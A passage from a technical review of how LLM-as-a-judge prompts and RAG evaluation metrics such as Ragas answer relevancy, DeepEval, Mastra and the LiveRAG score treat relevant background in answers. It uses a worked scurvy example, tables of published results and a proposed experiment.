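| o1 | 15.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.7% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.4% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 70.2% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 44.7% | 85.9% |

A score below 25% does not by itself prove a preference for longer answers, because a judge that always picked whichever answer came first would score zero. But the jump under the second prompt shows that most of these judges can spot the extra material. Under the first prompt they either didn't count it as a fault or, quite possibly, credited it as completeness. (Not every judge improved. Self-taught-evaluator-70B, a model trained specifically for judging, fell from 36.1% to 22.7%.)

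It is debatable whether the judges were wrong under the first prompt. Xu and colleagues checked their order of criteria against 411 pairs of summaries with human ratings. Among the 301 pairs that were equally factual, the summary people preferred overall was the more complete one 91% of the time and the more concise one 79%. People cared about both, but a reader who found the quotations helpful could reasonably choose the longer answer.

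### Scores for a single answer

All the LLM judges described so far compared two answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had judges score one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. They started with 50 questions whose answers a GPT-4o judge had rated highly, then had GPT-4o write 11 altered versions of each answer. One version was wordier, one was "richer" (with extra context, examples or flowery language), and one contained irrelevant details.

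Most of the six judges scored wordy answers slightly below the originals. GPT-4o, for example, gave the originals an average of 9.12 and the wordy ones 8.78. Gao and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubric emphasised correctness and relevance. JudgeLM, a model trained for judging, gave rich answers 8.82 and wordy ones 8.80, which Gao and colleagues describe as a minimal effect. Factual errors lowered scores much more, taking GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38.

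This is the closest published test to the missing test, but it measures overall quality, and its "rich" versions mix useful context with decoration. The original answers also averaged above 9, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise. Puzzlingly, Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if the GPT-4o judge still gave it at least 9, yet in the main test the same judge gave the versions with added references to authorities an average of 3.94. The judge may have used a different prompt for the selection. In any case, a drop of 0.34 points for wordiness is too small to be strong evidence.

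Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured the relevance of search passages rather than answers. Four small open models scored passages from 0 to 3 using variants of the UMBRELA prompt, which reserves the top score for passages entirely on topic. The models scored 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. Such judges therefore seem too generous about relevance rather than too strict.

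Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages while preserving their meaning. Shortening consistently lowered the relevance scores. Expansion raised low scores but could lower high ones. The drop in high scores is consistent with a penalty for extra text in good passages, but random variation between two gradings would also produce some of this pattern, because passages at the lowest level (0) or the highest (3) can move in only one direction.

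In another test, Yu and colleagues inserted one sentence at the start of an irrelevant passage. When the sentence answered the query without using its words, most models gave the passage a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models give too little credit for meaning when the words don't match. The models may instead have been following the rubric, under which a correct answer followed by irrelevant text should not get the top score. But Gemma, at least, was not applying the rubric strictly, because it gave most passages a 3 when the inserted sentence was just the query itself, which answers nothing.

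### What could reconcile the findings

These results are compatible in principle, because a judge whose overall verdicts favor longer answers can still give a knowledge-rich answer a low relevance score. In the scurvy example, a judge asked to name the better answer might choose Answer B because it covers symptoms and treatment. The same judge might mark B down on a relevance scale like that of Mehrabi and colleagues, which deducts a point for a minor tangent.

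ContextualJudgeBench provides the best evidence that the criterion matters, because changing it reversed several judges' usual verdict on the same pairs. Both prompts asked judges to compare two answers, so the experiment does not show whether scoring one answer alone would by itself affect the judgment.

Comparing Soumik's pairwise results with the pointwise scores from Gao and colleagues does not isolate that effect, because differences between the judge models would explain the contrast just as well. GPT-4o was a judge in both studies and did not reward length in either, at least with Soumik's plain prompt. Gemini and Llama 3.3 did reward length in Soumik's study, but Gao and colleagues did not test them.

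The kind of material probably matters too. Judges may reward new information and ignore or dislike repetition. That would fit their bias toward informative answers, which remains when length is equal. It fits less well with the three judges that preferred Soumik's filler, unless they treated the elaboration as information. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies compares useful claims with padding of the same length.

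### The missing experiment

A search of a preprint archive in December 2026 found no experiment that adds only true background to correct answers and measures how the relevance score changes, though a single search could have missed one.

Researchers would start with correct, terse answers and add one kind of material at a time. Any addition makes an answer longer, so the additions need to be the same length. For the question about scurvy, the original answer could be "A lack of vitamin C in the diet causes scurvy", followed by one of these 14-word sentences.

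| Version | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Padding | In other words, people who do not get enough vitamin C can develop scurvy. |
| Useful | Vitamin C treats scurvy, and most people who take it feel better within days. |
| Off-topic | Citrus trees come originally from Asia, and farmers now grow them in many countries. |
| False | Scurvy is contagious, so people can catch it by sharing food with a sufferer. |

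Let R be the average relevance score of each version. R(padding) − R(original) estimates the effect of saying more without adding information. R(useful) − R(padding) gives the effect of useful content at equal length, and R(off-topic) − R(useful) shows whether the judge scores stray facts differently from helpful ones. The false version tests whether the relevance score is independent of truth.

Appending fixed sentences is safer than asking a model to rewrite the answer. A rewrite can change the original claims or, as in 16 of Soumik's pairs, fail to make the text longer. If a model writes the additions, a program should count the words and send back any that miss the target. Zarei and colleagues needed this check because the first drafts from their four models landed within 10% of the requested length only 7% to 60% of the time. Formatting should also stay the same.

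Most original answers will probably get full marks for relevance, so random variation could only lower their scores. Scoring a paraphrase of the original with nothing added would show how large that effect is. The effect matters less when comparing additions with each other, because they are all made to the same answer.

Several people need to rate how useful each added sentence is to someone asking the question, without seeing the judges' scores, and also rate the relevance of the full answers. If people lower the relevance score for the treatment sentence as much as the judge does, the judge is applying a common standard, not making an error. One labeller is too few, because human evaluators in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* gave inconsistent preferences on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

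The same judges should also compare the versions in pairs, to test whether comparing answers changes the result. They should do this once when told to judge relevance and once when told to judge overall quality, seeing each pair in both orders and being allowed to call it equal. In the summary study, when judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Adding both an "Equal" option and a reflection step cut disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

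A fairly small experiment would be enough. If the score difference between two versions of an answer varies across questions with a standard deviation of one point, about 200 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points at the 5% significance level. With 50 questions, as in the studies by Soumik and by Gao and colleagues, the average difference would have to be about 0.4 points for the same chance of detection. Researchers should report results separately for each judge and rubric, because if one judge adds half a point for background and another deducts half a point, the average will show no effect.

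## Relevance computed by guessing the question from the answer

Most LLM judges score relevance directly. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced an indirect method, in which a model reads only the answer and guesses the question. The closer the guesses are to the user's actual question, the higher the score.

Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, has a relevance metric called answer relevancy or response relevancy that is still in common use. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, and software such as ValidMind's *ResponseRelevancy* test and AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* metric implements it. Part of its appeal is that it needs no reference answer or rubric.

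### How the score works

A language model first writes N questions that the answer would fit. An embedding model then turns each guess, and the original question, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, a program measures how similar each guess is to the original question and takes the average:

Answer relevancy = (1/N) × Σ cos(Eᵢ, E₀), where cos(Eᵢ, E₀) = (Eᵢ · E₀) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖E₀‖)

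E₀ is the embedding of the original question, and Eᵢ is the embedding of guess i. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and can in theory fall to −1, though scores are usually between 0 and 1. The default N is 3, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy* page, and Ragas' *Metrics* reference gives 3 to 5 as the ideal range.

AutoRAG-Research, which copies the core logic of Ragas, scores an answer 0 if the model flags it as non-committal (such as "I don't know") every time it guesses the question. This stops evasive answers from earning credit just for mentioning the topic, but it also gives 0 to a system that correctly says its documents don't contain the answer. The test set Brabant used includes 15 questions for which that is the expected reply.

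Even a perfect terse answer can score below 1, because the guessed question may be worded differently from the original. In an example from the Ragas documentation, an answer that gives only the date scores 0.917 on the question "When was the first super bowl?" The score of a knowledge-rich answer therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a terse answer to the same question.

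### Why background lowers the score

When an answer contains extra material, the model can generate questions about that too. The table below uses made-up questions and similarity scores to show how this could affect the two scurvy answers.

| Guess from Answer A | Similarity | Guess from Answer B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the cause of scurvy? | 0.98 | What is the cause of scurvy? | 0.98 |
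| What leads to scurvy? | 0.97 | What are the symptoms of scurvy, and how do doctors treat it? | 0.76 |
| Which deficiency causes scurvy? | 0.96 | Why does the body need vitamin C? | 0.72 |
| **Mean** | **0.97** | **Mean** | **0.82** |

Answer B loses 0.15 although it answers the question and contains no errors. With only three guesses, the score depends a lot on luck. If the last guess from B had been "What leads to scurvy?", its mean would have been 0.90. More guesses would make the score steadier but would not remove the penalty, because some would still be about symptoms or treatment.

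An incomplete answer loses points in the same way. In another example from the documentation, the question is where France is and what its capital is. An answer that gives only the location leads to three guessed questions about location. A score of 0.82 could therefore mean that an answer included too little or too much.

Es and colleagues wanted the score to fall for incomplete answers and redundant information, regardless of factual accuracy, and the current Ragas documentation lists "unnecessary details" among the faults that lower it. But in the calculation, a detail lowers the score if it leads the model to generate a different question, and no step checks whether the detail is necessary or useful.

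This scoring method could have perverse effects. Padding that repeats the cause of scurvy is redundant, but it should keep the guessed questions close to the original and lower the score only a little. The treatment claim is useful, but it can lead the model to guess a question about treatment. It could therefore easily lower the score more than the claim about citrus trees, which the model might ignore as a stray remark. The false claim that scurvy is contagious would probably lower the score about as much as a true claim about how people get it. These are predictions from how the score works, not experimental results.

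The relevance score also depends on the embedding model. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) ran Ragas on 715 questions about telecom standards, using the open model Mistral 7B both to answer and to judge. For answers based on the right passage, average relevance was 0.90 with one embedding model, 0.78 with another, and 0.55 with a version of the second that they had adapted to telecom text. Average faithfulness was 0.91 all three times, so the answers probably changed little. A pass mark of 0.8 that works with one embedding model would fail nearly every answer with another.

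The same study supports the claim that the metric ignores accuracy. With the embedding model that gave 0.78, retrieving the wrong passage cut factual correctness from 0.77 to 0.24, while relevance fell only to 0.74. Roychowdhury and colleagues also inspected the guessed questions and found that some were trivial paraphrases and others were wrong. They concluded that the relevance score was hard to interpret, mainly because it treats cosine similarity as an absolute measure.

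### Very short answers

An answer can also be too short for a model to guess the question, as "1967" would be for the Super Bowl question. Abeyratne, Wiratunga and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AlignLLM* with a related method, in which several models guess the question and then answer their own guesses. The score combines the similarity between the questions with the similarity between the answers.

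In a test on 600 correct answers from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, one-word answers had an average relevance score of 0.61, medium-length answers 0.74 and the longest answers 0.77. Small language models then added about 8 to 12 words to each one-word answer, using details from the question. This raised the simplest version of the score by 2% to 67%, depending on the embedding model.

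Ragas probably has the same weakness, since it also depends on guessing the question. But the gain isn't evidence that background helps, because the added words were meant to restate the question without adding facts. So Ragas probably gives its highest scores to answers that, like Answer A, restate the question in a full sentence and then stop.

### How well the score matches human ratings

The original validation is now mostly of historical interest. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write and answer a question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages, then answer it again "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair and agreed about 90% of the time. Ragas matched their choice in 78% of pairs. ChatGPT matched it in 52% when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when it picked the better answer.

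Newer models have largely erased that advantage. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) compared the same three approaches in Romanian and English, using Gemini models. The Romanian test had 100 pairs, each with a complete answer and an evasive or partial one. The table shows how often each approach matched the human choice.

| Judge and language | Guessing the question | Scoring from 0 to 10 | Picking the better answer |
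|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Romanian | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Romanian | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Romanian | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 68% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 84% | 70% | 82% |

Asking a model to pick the better answer beat guessing the question in five of the six cases. Some of the gaps could be due to chance, but these results give little reason to guess the question instead of asking a good model directly. More importantly, the worse answer in both studies was meant to say too little, so neither study tested whether people agree with the metric when an answer says more than the question asked.

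Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, rebuilt the Ragas metrics for the programming language R and tested them on 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The RAG system was instructed to answer "fully and truthfully". Two people rated the relevance of each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and substantial irrelevant material was one reason for a 0.5. To compare the metric with these ratings, Rehman and colleagues converted its scores above 0.75 to 1, those below 0.25 to 0, and the rest to 0.5.

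Both annotators gave full marks to all 60 answers about anatomy and social media. The metric gave nine of them less than full marks, including one 0. In the *Alice* set, the annotators found a few answers less than fully relevant, but the metric mostly marked down different ones. Its weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.066, slightly worse than chance.

Rehman and colleagues describe the overall agreement as strong because the metric matched the annotators exactly on 80% to 90% of answers. But a program that gave every answer a 1 would have matched them perfectly on the first two sets. The test does show that the metric was stricter than the annotators, who could have penalised irrelevant material but didn't. A penalty for background would explain this, but so would poor guesses at the question or an embedding model that gives low similarity scores. Rehman and colleagues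 do not trace the low scores to extra material.

Converting the scores to three levels also hides moderate penalties. In the invented example, Answer A's 0.97 and Answer B's 0.82 would both become 1, so the metric would be counted as agreeing with anyone who found both answers fully relevant.

Brabant compared metrics from Ragas and three other libraries with human scores for a company's RAG system. The metrics from RAGChecker, a library that breaks answers into claims, correlated very strongly with the human scores. Faithfulness metrics correlated weakly because, according to Brabant, they don't use the reference answer. Ragas relevancy doesn't use it either, so it can't detect the factual errors that the human scale penalises heavily.

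Even a strong correlation with human scores would not have shown that a metric measures relevance. Brabant points out that a metric that measured only question difficulty would also correlate with those scores, because systems answer easy questions better. Ragas relevancy is vulnerable to this problem because some questions are easier to guess than others. Brabant recommends including at least two RAG systems so that evaluators can compare different answers to the same question. A test of knowledge-rich answers needs the same comparison to show whether Answer B scores below Answer A on the scurvy question.

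### Repairs

A simple change would be to use the highest similarity instead of the mean. In the invented example, both answers would then score 0.98, because at least one guess from each is about the cause. But a rambling answer would also score well if one guess closely matched the question, so a developer who used the maximum would need a separate score for concision.

*SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) makes more elaborate changes. It raises the number of guesses to five and adds two steps, masking and the removal of one segment at a time. Its dataset has 1,412 questions about natural hazards, such as how a transport planner should prepare for hurricanes.

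Masking is meant to prevent answers from scoring well just because they repeat the question's key terms. A language model replaces terms such as "electrical grid" with placeholders such as "[INFRASTRUCTURE]", then guesses the question from the masked answer. Answer A might become "A lack of [NUTRIENT] in the diet causes [DISEASE]", and a model could still guess that the question was about a cause. Once masked, a vague answer that only mentioned scurvy and vitamin C several times would contain much less information about the question.

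This makes the score a better test of whether an answer responds to the question, but the score still penalizes useful background. Symptoms and treatment remain in the answer after masking, so the model can still generate questions about them. The penalty could even grow, because masking removes the word "scurvy", which a guessed question about treatment would otherwise share with the original question.

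Masked scores also depend on which model guesses the question. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.69 and Gemini 2.5's averaged 0.68. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they averaged 0.73 and 0.83 respectively. Shomee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were more specific, so the more detailed answers scored lower on relevance under Qwen. This is consistent with a penalty for detail, though the two answering models differ in many other ways.

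The second step is more promising for knowledge-rich answers, because it looks at each part separately. It uses a reranker, a model that search systems use to score how well a text matches a query. If R(q, a) is the reranker's score for answer a to question q, the contribution of segment i is:

Δᵢ = R(q, a) − R(q, a without segment i)

A positive Δ means the segment raises the relevance score, and a negative Δ means the answer would score better without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Answer B scores 6.0 in full, 2.5 without the sentence on the cause, and 6.4 without the one on citrus trees. The contributions are then +3.5 and −0.4, so a developer can see that the citrus sentence is the one to cut, which the Ragas average doesn't show.

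However, the reranker measures relevance to the question, not usefulness to the reader, so it might give the treatment sentence a negative Δ as well. Removing one segment at a time can also mislead when segments depend on each other. If two sentences both give the cause, removing either changes little, so both look unimportant. A reranker may also fail to detect the link between the collagen claim and the bleeding gums.

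Shomee and colleagues use the contributions to put the most relevant segments first, after any introduction. This could help readers find the answer, but it doesn't remove irrelevant material or show how much background to keep. The new order differed from the original in 1,393 of GPT-4o's answers and 1,397 of Gemini's, and they take this as evidence that the reranker meaningfully reweights the points. This is weak evidence, because random shuffling would have a similar effect. With five segments, only one of the 120 possible orders matches the original.

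We can't yet tell from human ratings whether these repairs work. Ten annotators rated 50 of the answers, two per answer, and the rank correlation between their relevance ratings was only 0.22. The automated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.33 with GPT-4o as the evaluator and 0.32 with Qwen. Shomee and colleagues consider this reasonable because it exceeds the agreement between people, but that agreement is so low that slightly exceeding it is weak evidence that the automated scores are accurate.

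## Relevance as the share of claims or paragraphs that count

A judge can score an answer by the share of its statements that are relevant, rather than by guessing the question. It splits the answer into statements and labels each one relevant or irrelevant. Unlike most rating scales, this ratio reflects how much of the answer is irrelevant. One irrelevant statement in twenty lowers the score by 0.05, and ten lower it by 0.5. A developer can also see which statements lowered the score.

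DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* metric is about as simple as the method gets. DeepEval is a toolkit for testing applications built on language models, and Databricks customers can also run the metric through MLflow, a platform for machine-learning projects. A language model extracts all the statements in the answer, then classifies each as relevant to the input or not:

Answer relevancy = number of relevant statements / total number of statements

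The metric uses no reference answer, so the judge can compare the answer only with the question. The default judge is GPT-5.4, and the default pass mark is 0.5.

Answer B on scurvy has two direct claims, five useful ones and one off-topic one. If the judge counts useful claims as relevant, B scores 7/8 = 0.875. If it counts only direct claims, B scores 2/8 = 0.25 and fails. Answer A scores 1 in both cases, so the gap between the two answers depends almost entirely on whether the judge counts useful claims as relevant.

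Preamble, caveats and tangents lower the score "even when the core answer is correct", according to DeepEval's documentation, which recommends a setting that lists the statements the judge flagged. The list helps, but readers often need caveats, so a developer who deletes every flagged statement could easily make the answers worse.

A port of the metric to the Elixir programming language has a more specific rule for background. In DeepEvalEx's *Answer Relevancy Metric*, the judge labels each statement "yes", "no" or "idk" ("I don't know"). Supporting information that doesn't directly answer the question gets "idk", which counts as relevant. The port may differ from DeepEval's current default prompt, but if both use this rule, B should score at least 0.875.

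The port's examples also show that the line between the labels is unclear. In one example, the question is about a laptop's features, and the year the company was founded gets an "idk" and full credit. In another, the question is about the programming languages an interface supports, and the location of the company's office gets a "no". Both facts are background about the company, and it is hard to see why only one deserves credit. A judge that followed the first example could also credit the citrus claim and give B a perfect score.

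### Four ways to count a useful claim

Other tools use a middle label but give it less credit. Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, gives a statement full weight if it is a direct match, 0.3 if the judge is unsure, and zero if it is irrelevant. If the judge is unsure about all five useful claims, Answer B gets (2 + 5 × 0.3) / 8 = 0.44.

A fourth option is to leave useful claims out of the calculation altogether. The table compares the options, assuming that the judge labels every claim as intended.

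| Treatment of useful claims | Answer A | B without citrus | Full B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Weight of 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Left out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Relevant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

With any weight below 1, adding useful background lowers the score of an otherwise perfect answer. With Mastra's weight, adding only the treatment claim to Answer A would lower its score from 1 to 0.77. In Mastra's guide to the scores, 0.4 to 0.6 means that the response partially answers the query, which would be misleading for B because it answers the question in full.

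Giving useful claims full weight has a subtler drawback, which is that they dilute stray ones. An answer with the two direct claims and the citrus claim scores 0.67. Adding the five useful claims raises the score to 0.88, even with the citrus claim still there. That may be acceptable, since one stray sentence matters less in a longer answer, but a model could also make up for irrelevant material by writing more. Leaving useful claims out of the score avoids both problems.

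A developer also can't tell from a single ratio which kind of claim lowered it. AX Foundry, which publishes a similar metric, reports the number of relevant, irrelevant and ambiguous statements along with the score. With those counts, a developer could recalculate the score under any row of the table.

DeepEval now has two other modes that use Jev, a model that answers set questions with probabilities. In the hybrid mode, a language model still extracts the statements, and Jev estimates the probability that each is relevant. A statement counts as relevant above 0.65, irrelevant below 0.35, and borderline in between. Useful claims probably fall in the borderline group fairly often.

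In the other mode, Jev judges the whole answer at once on three questions. Whether every statement is relevant has a weight of 2, while whether the answer directly addresses the question and how much of it is relevant have a weight of 1 each. If Jev accepts the useful claims but rates the citrus claim as certainly irrelevant, B would get 0 on the first question, 1 on the second and perhaps 0.875 on the third. The weighted average would be 0.47, just below the default pass mark, whereas the ordinary ratio would give B 0.875. Half the weight is on the first question, which an answer can fail because of a single irrelevant claim, much as one such claim can keep it from the top level of a strict rating scale.

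### The official LiveRAG score

The organisers of the LiveRAG contest left useful claims out of their relevance measure, but gave credit for some of them elsewhere. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) give the formulas in *SIGIR 2025*. The formulas are less strict than the rating prompts that teams wrote to approximate them.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted claims from the reference answer and labelled each one direct, useful or useless. It then checked whether the system's answer implied each direct and useful claim (1 point), neither implied nor contradicted it (0) or contradicted it (−1). Coverage is a weighted average of these points:

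Coverage = 0.7 × average over direct reference claims + 0.3 × average over useful reference claims

If the reference has no useful claims, the direct ones get all the weight. The judge also extracted and labelled the claims in the system's answer, to calculate relatedness:

Relatedness = direct claims / (direct claims + useless claims)

Useful claims appear nowhere in this formula, so they neither help nor hurt. Correctness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is pulled towards the lower one:

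Correctness = 2 × coverage × relatedness / (coverage + relatedness)

The organisers then rescaled correctness to run from −1 to 2. The table gives the scores before rescaling. It uses the fuller reference answer on scurvy, which has both direct claims and two useful ones (on collagen and treatment).

| Answer | Coverage | Relatedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B without citrus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
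| Full B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Full B, if the judge calls its useful claims useless | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Full B scores slightly below A, but only because of the citrus trees. Without them, the knowledge-rich answer scores well above the terse one. Few of the other methods covered so far can produce this sensible result.

The last row assumes that the labels on the reference claims stay the same. A consistently strict judge would also label the collagen and treatment claims in the reference useless, which would remove them from coverage. B would still score 0.40, but A would rise to 1.00.

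*LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the contest's dataset, defines a useful claim as one that is useful for answering the question, and a useless claim as one that is unrelated or unhelpful for answering it. If someone asks what causes scurvy, the fact that vitamin C treats it helps that person but doesn't help answer the question. A judge that applies these definitions literally could therefore label the claim useless. The dataset includes the labels for the claims in all 895 reference answers, so researchers could check how the judge treated background information in them.

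Under these formulas, a system that can't see the reference also can't tell whether adding background will raise or lower its score. If the treatment claim is in the reference, adding it to Answer A raises correctness from 0.82 to 0.92 when the judge calls it useful, and lowers it to 0.75 when the judge calls it useless. Adding a useful claim that isn't in the reference, such as how long scurvy takes to appear, at best leaves the score unchanged, and lowers it to 0.68 if the judge calls the claim useless. A team trying to win would probably include only the background it expected to be in the reference.

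A useless claim lowers relatedness most on questions with short answers. One such claim lowers the score by a third when an answer has two direct claims, but by only an eleventh when it has ten. Adding useful claims doesn't reduce the drop, because the denominator excludes them.

The formula may be too lenient with extra claims. Some of the contest's questions explicitly request a short answer with only the essential information, while others request background and detail. Even for the first group, a claim that the judge labels useful doesn't lower the score, although the user has said they don't want it.

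Carmel and colleagues found that questions requesting a concise answer were relatively difficult, and suggest that this is because developers typically train models to elaborate. If they are right, the judge must have labelled some of the elaboration as useless or as contradicting the reference, since useful claims can't lower the score. But this is only weak evidence, because the differences between most kinds of question were not statistically significant.

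Background could also lower the contest's other score, faithfulness, which covers every claim, including useful ones. If the retrieved passages supported the cause of scurvy but didn't mention the rest, A would get 1 and B would get 2/8 = 0.25. A system that took its background from the passages would avoid this penalty.

Finally, the judge graded only the first 300 words of each answer, to save money, so background after that point didn't affect the score. Background at the start could lower a long answer's score by pushing direct claims past the cut-off.

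### How the LiveRAG scores compared with human ones

Twenty-five teams submitted answers on time, in two sessions of 500 questions. All of them beat the same answering model without retrieval, which averaged 0.34 and 0.31 for correctness. The best teams averaged 1.20 and 1.23.

More than a dozen annotators graded the 13 leading teams' answers to the 105 questions that the two sessions shared. The organisers used Borda counts, a rank-based method, to combine the annotators' scores for coverage, relatedness and quality into one score. The table shows how closely the teams' automatic correctness scores tracked each human score.

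| Human score | Correlation with automatic correctness |
|---|---|
| Combined | 0.88 |
| Quality | 0.85 |
| Coverage | 0.82 |
| Relatedness | 0.60 |

The 0.88 is good evidence that the automatic score can separate strong systems from weak ones. The same four teams ranked highest on both the automatic score and the combined human score, though in a different order. The annotators ranked Ran and colleagues' system first, while the judge ranked it third, 0.02 points behind Cofala and colleagues' system.

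The 0.60 compares human relatedness with the whole correctness score, which also includes coverage, so it does not show whether the relatedness formula works. The organisers did not publish a separate automatic relatedness score for each team, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

Carmel and colleagues note that most teams scored extremely high on human relatedness, and ten of the 13 averaged at least 1.65 out of 2. Scores bunched near the top can weaken a correlation, but these ranged from 1.33 to 1.88, about as wide a spread as for coverage. Emory University's entry affected the correlation more. It had the lowest human relatedness score but a middling automatic one, and without it the correlation would be 0.74. With only 13 teams, the correlation is very imprecise anyway.

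All these correlations are also between team averages. They would look much the same if the judge mislabelled useful claims at a similar rate for every team, because each team's score would drop by about the same amount. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the judge labels background correctly, which matters most for Answer B.

### Claims, sentences and paragraphs

A ratio also depends on how the judge divides the text. Splitting B's three symptoms into separate claims changes the simple ratio by a fairly small amount, to 0.90 with a generous judge and 0.20 with a strict one.

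The LiveRAG score is more sensitive to how the judge counts direct claims. A judge could reasonably treat "a lack of vitamin C in the diet" as one claim instead of two. Full B would then have one direct claim and one useless claim, so its relatedness would fall from 0.67 to 0.50 and its correctness from 0.80 to 0.67.

Some judges label whole sentences. The French judge prompt in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) defines a relevant response as one that answers the question and introduces nothing off-topic, whether or not it is true. The judge reasons about each sentence, then gives it a 1 if it is fully relevant and a 0 if it is partly relevant but has at least one off-topic element. If B gave the cause of scurvy and the origin of citrus trees in one sentence, that sentence would get a 0 even though it contains the answer. The cause of scurvy would get a 1 if it were in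 a separate sentence.

Larger units, such as the paragraphs used in the benchmark ScholarQA-CS2, make this more extreme. If a paragraph contains one direct claim and four useful ones, a judge that labels each claim would give it 1/5 = 0.20 if strict and 1 if generous. A judge that labels the whole paragraph must either pass it, so the useful claims don't lower the score, or fail it, so the direct claim gets no credit. The result depends on whether the prompt requires the paragraph to contain something relevant or to contain nothing else.

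Paragraphs do have one advantage for knowledge-rich answers, because they keep claims in context. A judge that reads the collagen claim next to the one about bleeding gums can credit the link between them. Mastra's scorer uses smaller units but is meant to keep some of this benefit by preserving context when it splits the output.

When the judge scores paragraphs, layout can change the score even if the wording stays the same. B scores 1 if it is all one paragraph and the judge passes it, but 0.5 if the citrus claim has its own paragraph and the judge fails that paragraph. Claims are therefore probably the better unit for comparing models with different styles, as long as the judge can see the whole answer when it labels each claim.

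### Where fuller answers lost their lead

*WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a ratio can affect a comparison. The study generated emails from four fictional workplace projects and 100 questions about them, then tested two systems, ReAct and an adapted version of Onyx. Both systems ran on GPT-5.4, which was also the judge. The relevance prompt labels statements "superfluous" if they are correct but not needed.

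| Question type and system | Completeness | Relevance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, ReAct | 0.665 | 0.571 | 0.765 |
| Short answers, Onyx | 0.601 | 0.680 | 0.766 |
| Long answers, ReAct | 0.496 | 0.757 | 0.717 |
| Long answers, Onyx | 0.428 | 0.619 | 0.679 |

The final score gives completeness and soundness (factual accuracy) a weight of 0.30 each, relevance and faithfulness 0.15 each, and readability 0.10. On questions with short answers, such as who worked on a task, ReAct leads by about 0.016 points on the other four scores combined, but adding relevance removes that lead. Sutradhar and colleagues think ReAct tends to include broader context while Onyx gives more targeted answers.

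On questions that call for long answers, such as project status reports, ReAct scored higher on both completeness and relevance. Fuller answers seem to lose relevance points mainly when the question is narrow, like the one about scurvy.

No human graders checked whether ReAct's extra context on the short questions was useful to an employee or just clutter, so it is unclear whether its lower relevance scores were justified. The judge was also given the reference answer when it scored relevance, so it may have treated true and useful statements as superfluous because the reference left them out.

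## Comparison with a short reference answer

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to decide which claims are relevant, because it can check which ones the reference contains. The LiveRAG organisers used their reference answers only to find what a system's answer had left out. Other methods also count anything in the answer that the reference lacks as an error. A true fact can then lower the score because the person who wrote the reference didn't mention it.

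### How true facts become false positives

Ragas' *Answer Correctness* metric works this way. A language model sorts the statements in the answer and the reference into true positives (TP), which are in both, false positives (FP), which are only in the answer, and false negatives (FN), which are only in the reference. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the answer's claims that the reference contains. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of the reference's claims that the answer contains. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

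F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN) / 2)

The short reference on scurvy has only the two direct claims. Answer A matches it exactly and scores 1.0. Answer B has the same two claims and six others, so it scores 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. The fuller reference adds the claims about collagen and treatment. Against this reference, A has two false negatives and scores 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. B has four true positives and four false positives and scores 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67.

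The table shows what happens as the reference includes more of B's useful claims.

| Useful claims in the reference | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (short reference) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 (fuller reference) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The answers are the same in every row, so which one scores better depends only on the length of the reference answer.

F1 treats an extra claim the same as a missing one. In an example from Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, a related metric, the answer is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and the reference also gives the tower's height. The score is 0.67. Swapping the two texts would give the same score, although the answer would then contain everything in the reference and one more true fact.

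The penalty is largest when the reference is short. An answer that contains all r claims in the reference and k others scores 2r / (2r + k). Two extra claims lower the score by a third when the reference has two claims, but by only 9% when it has ten.

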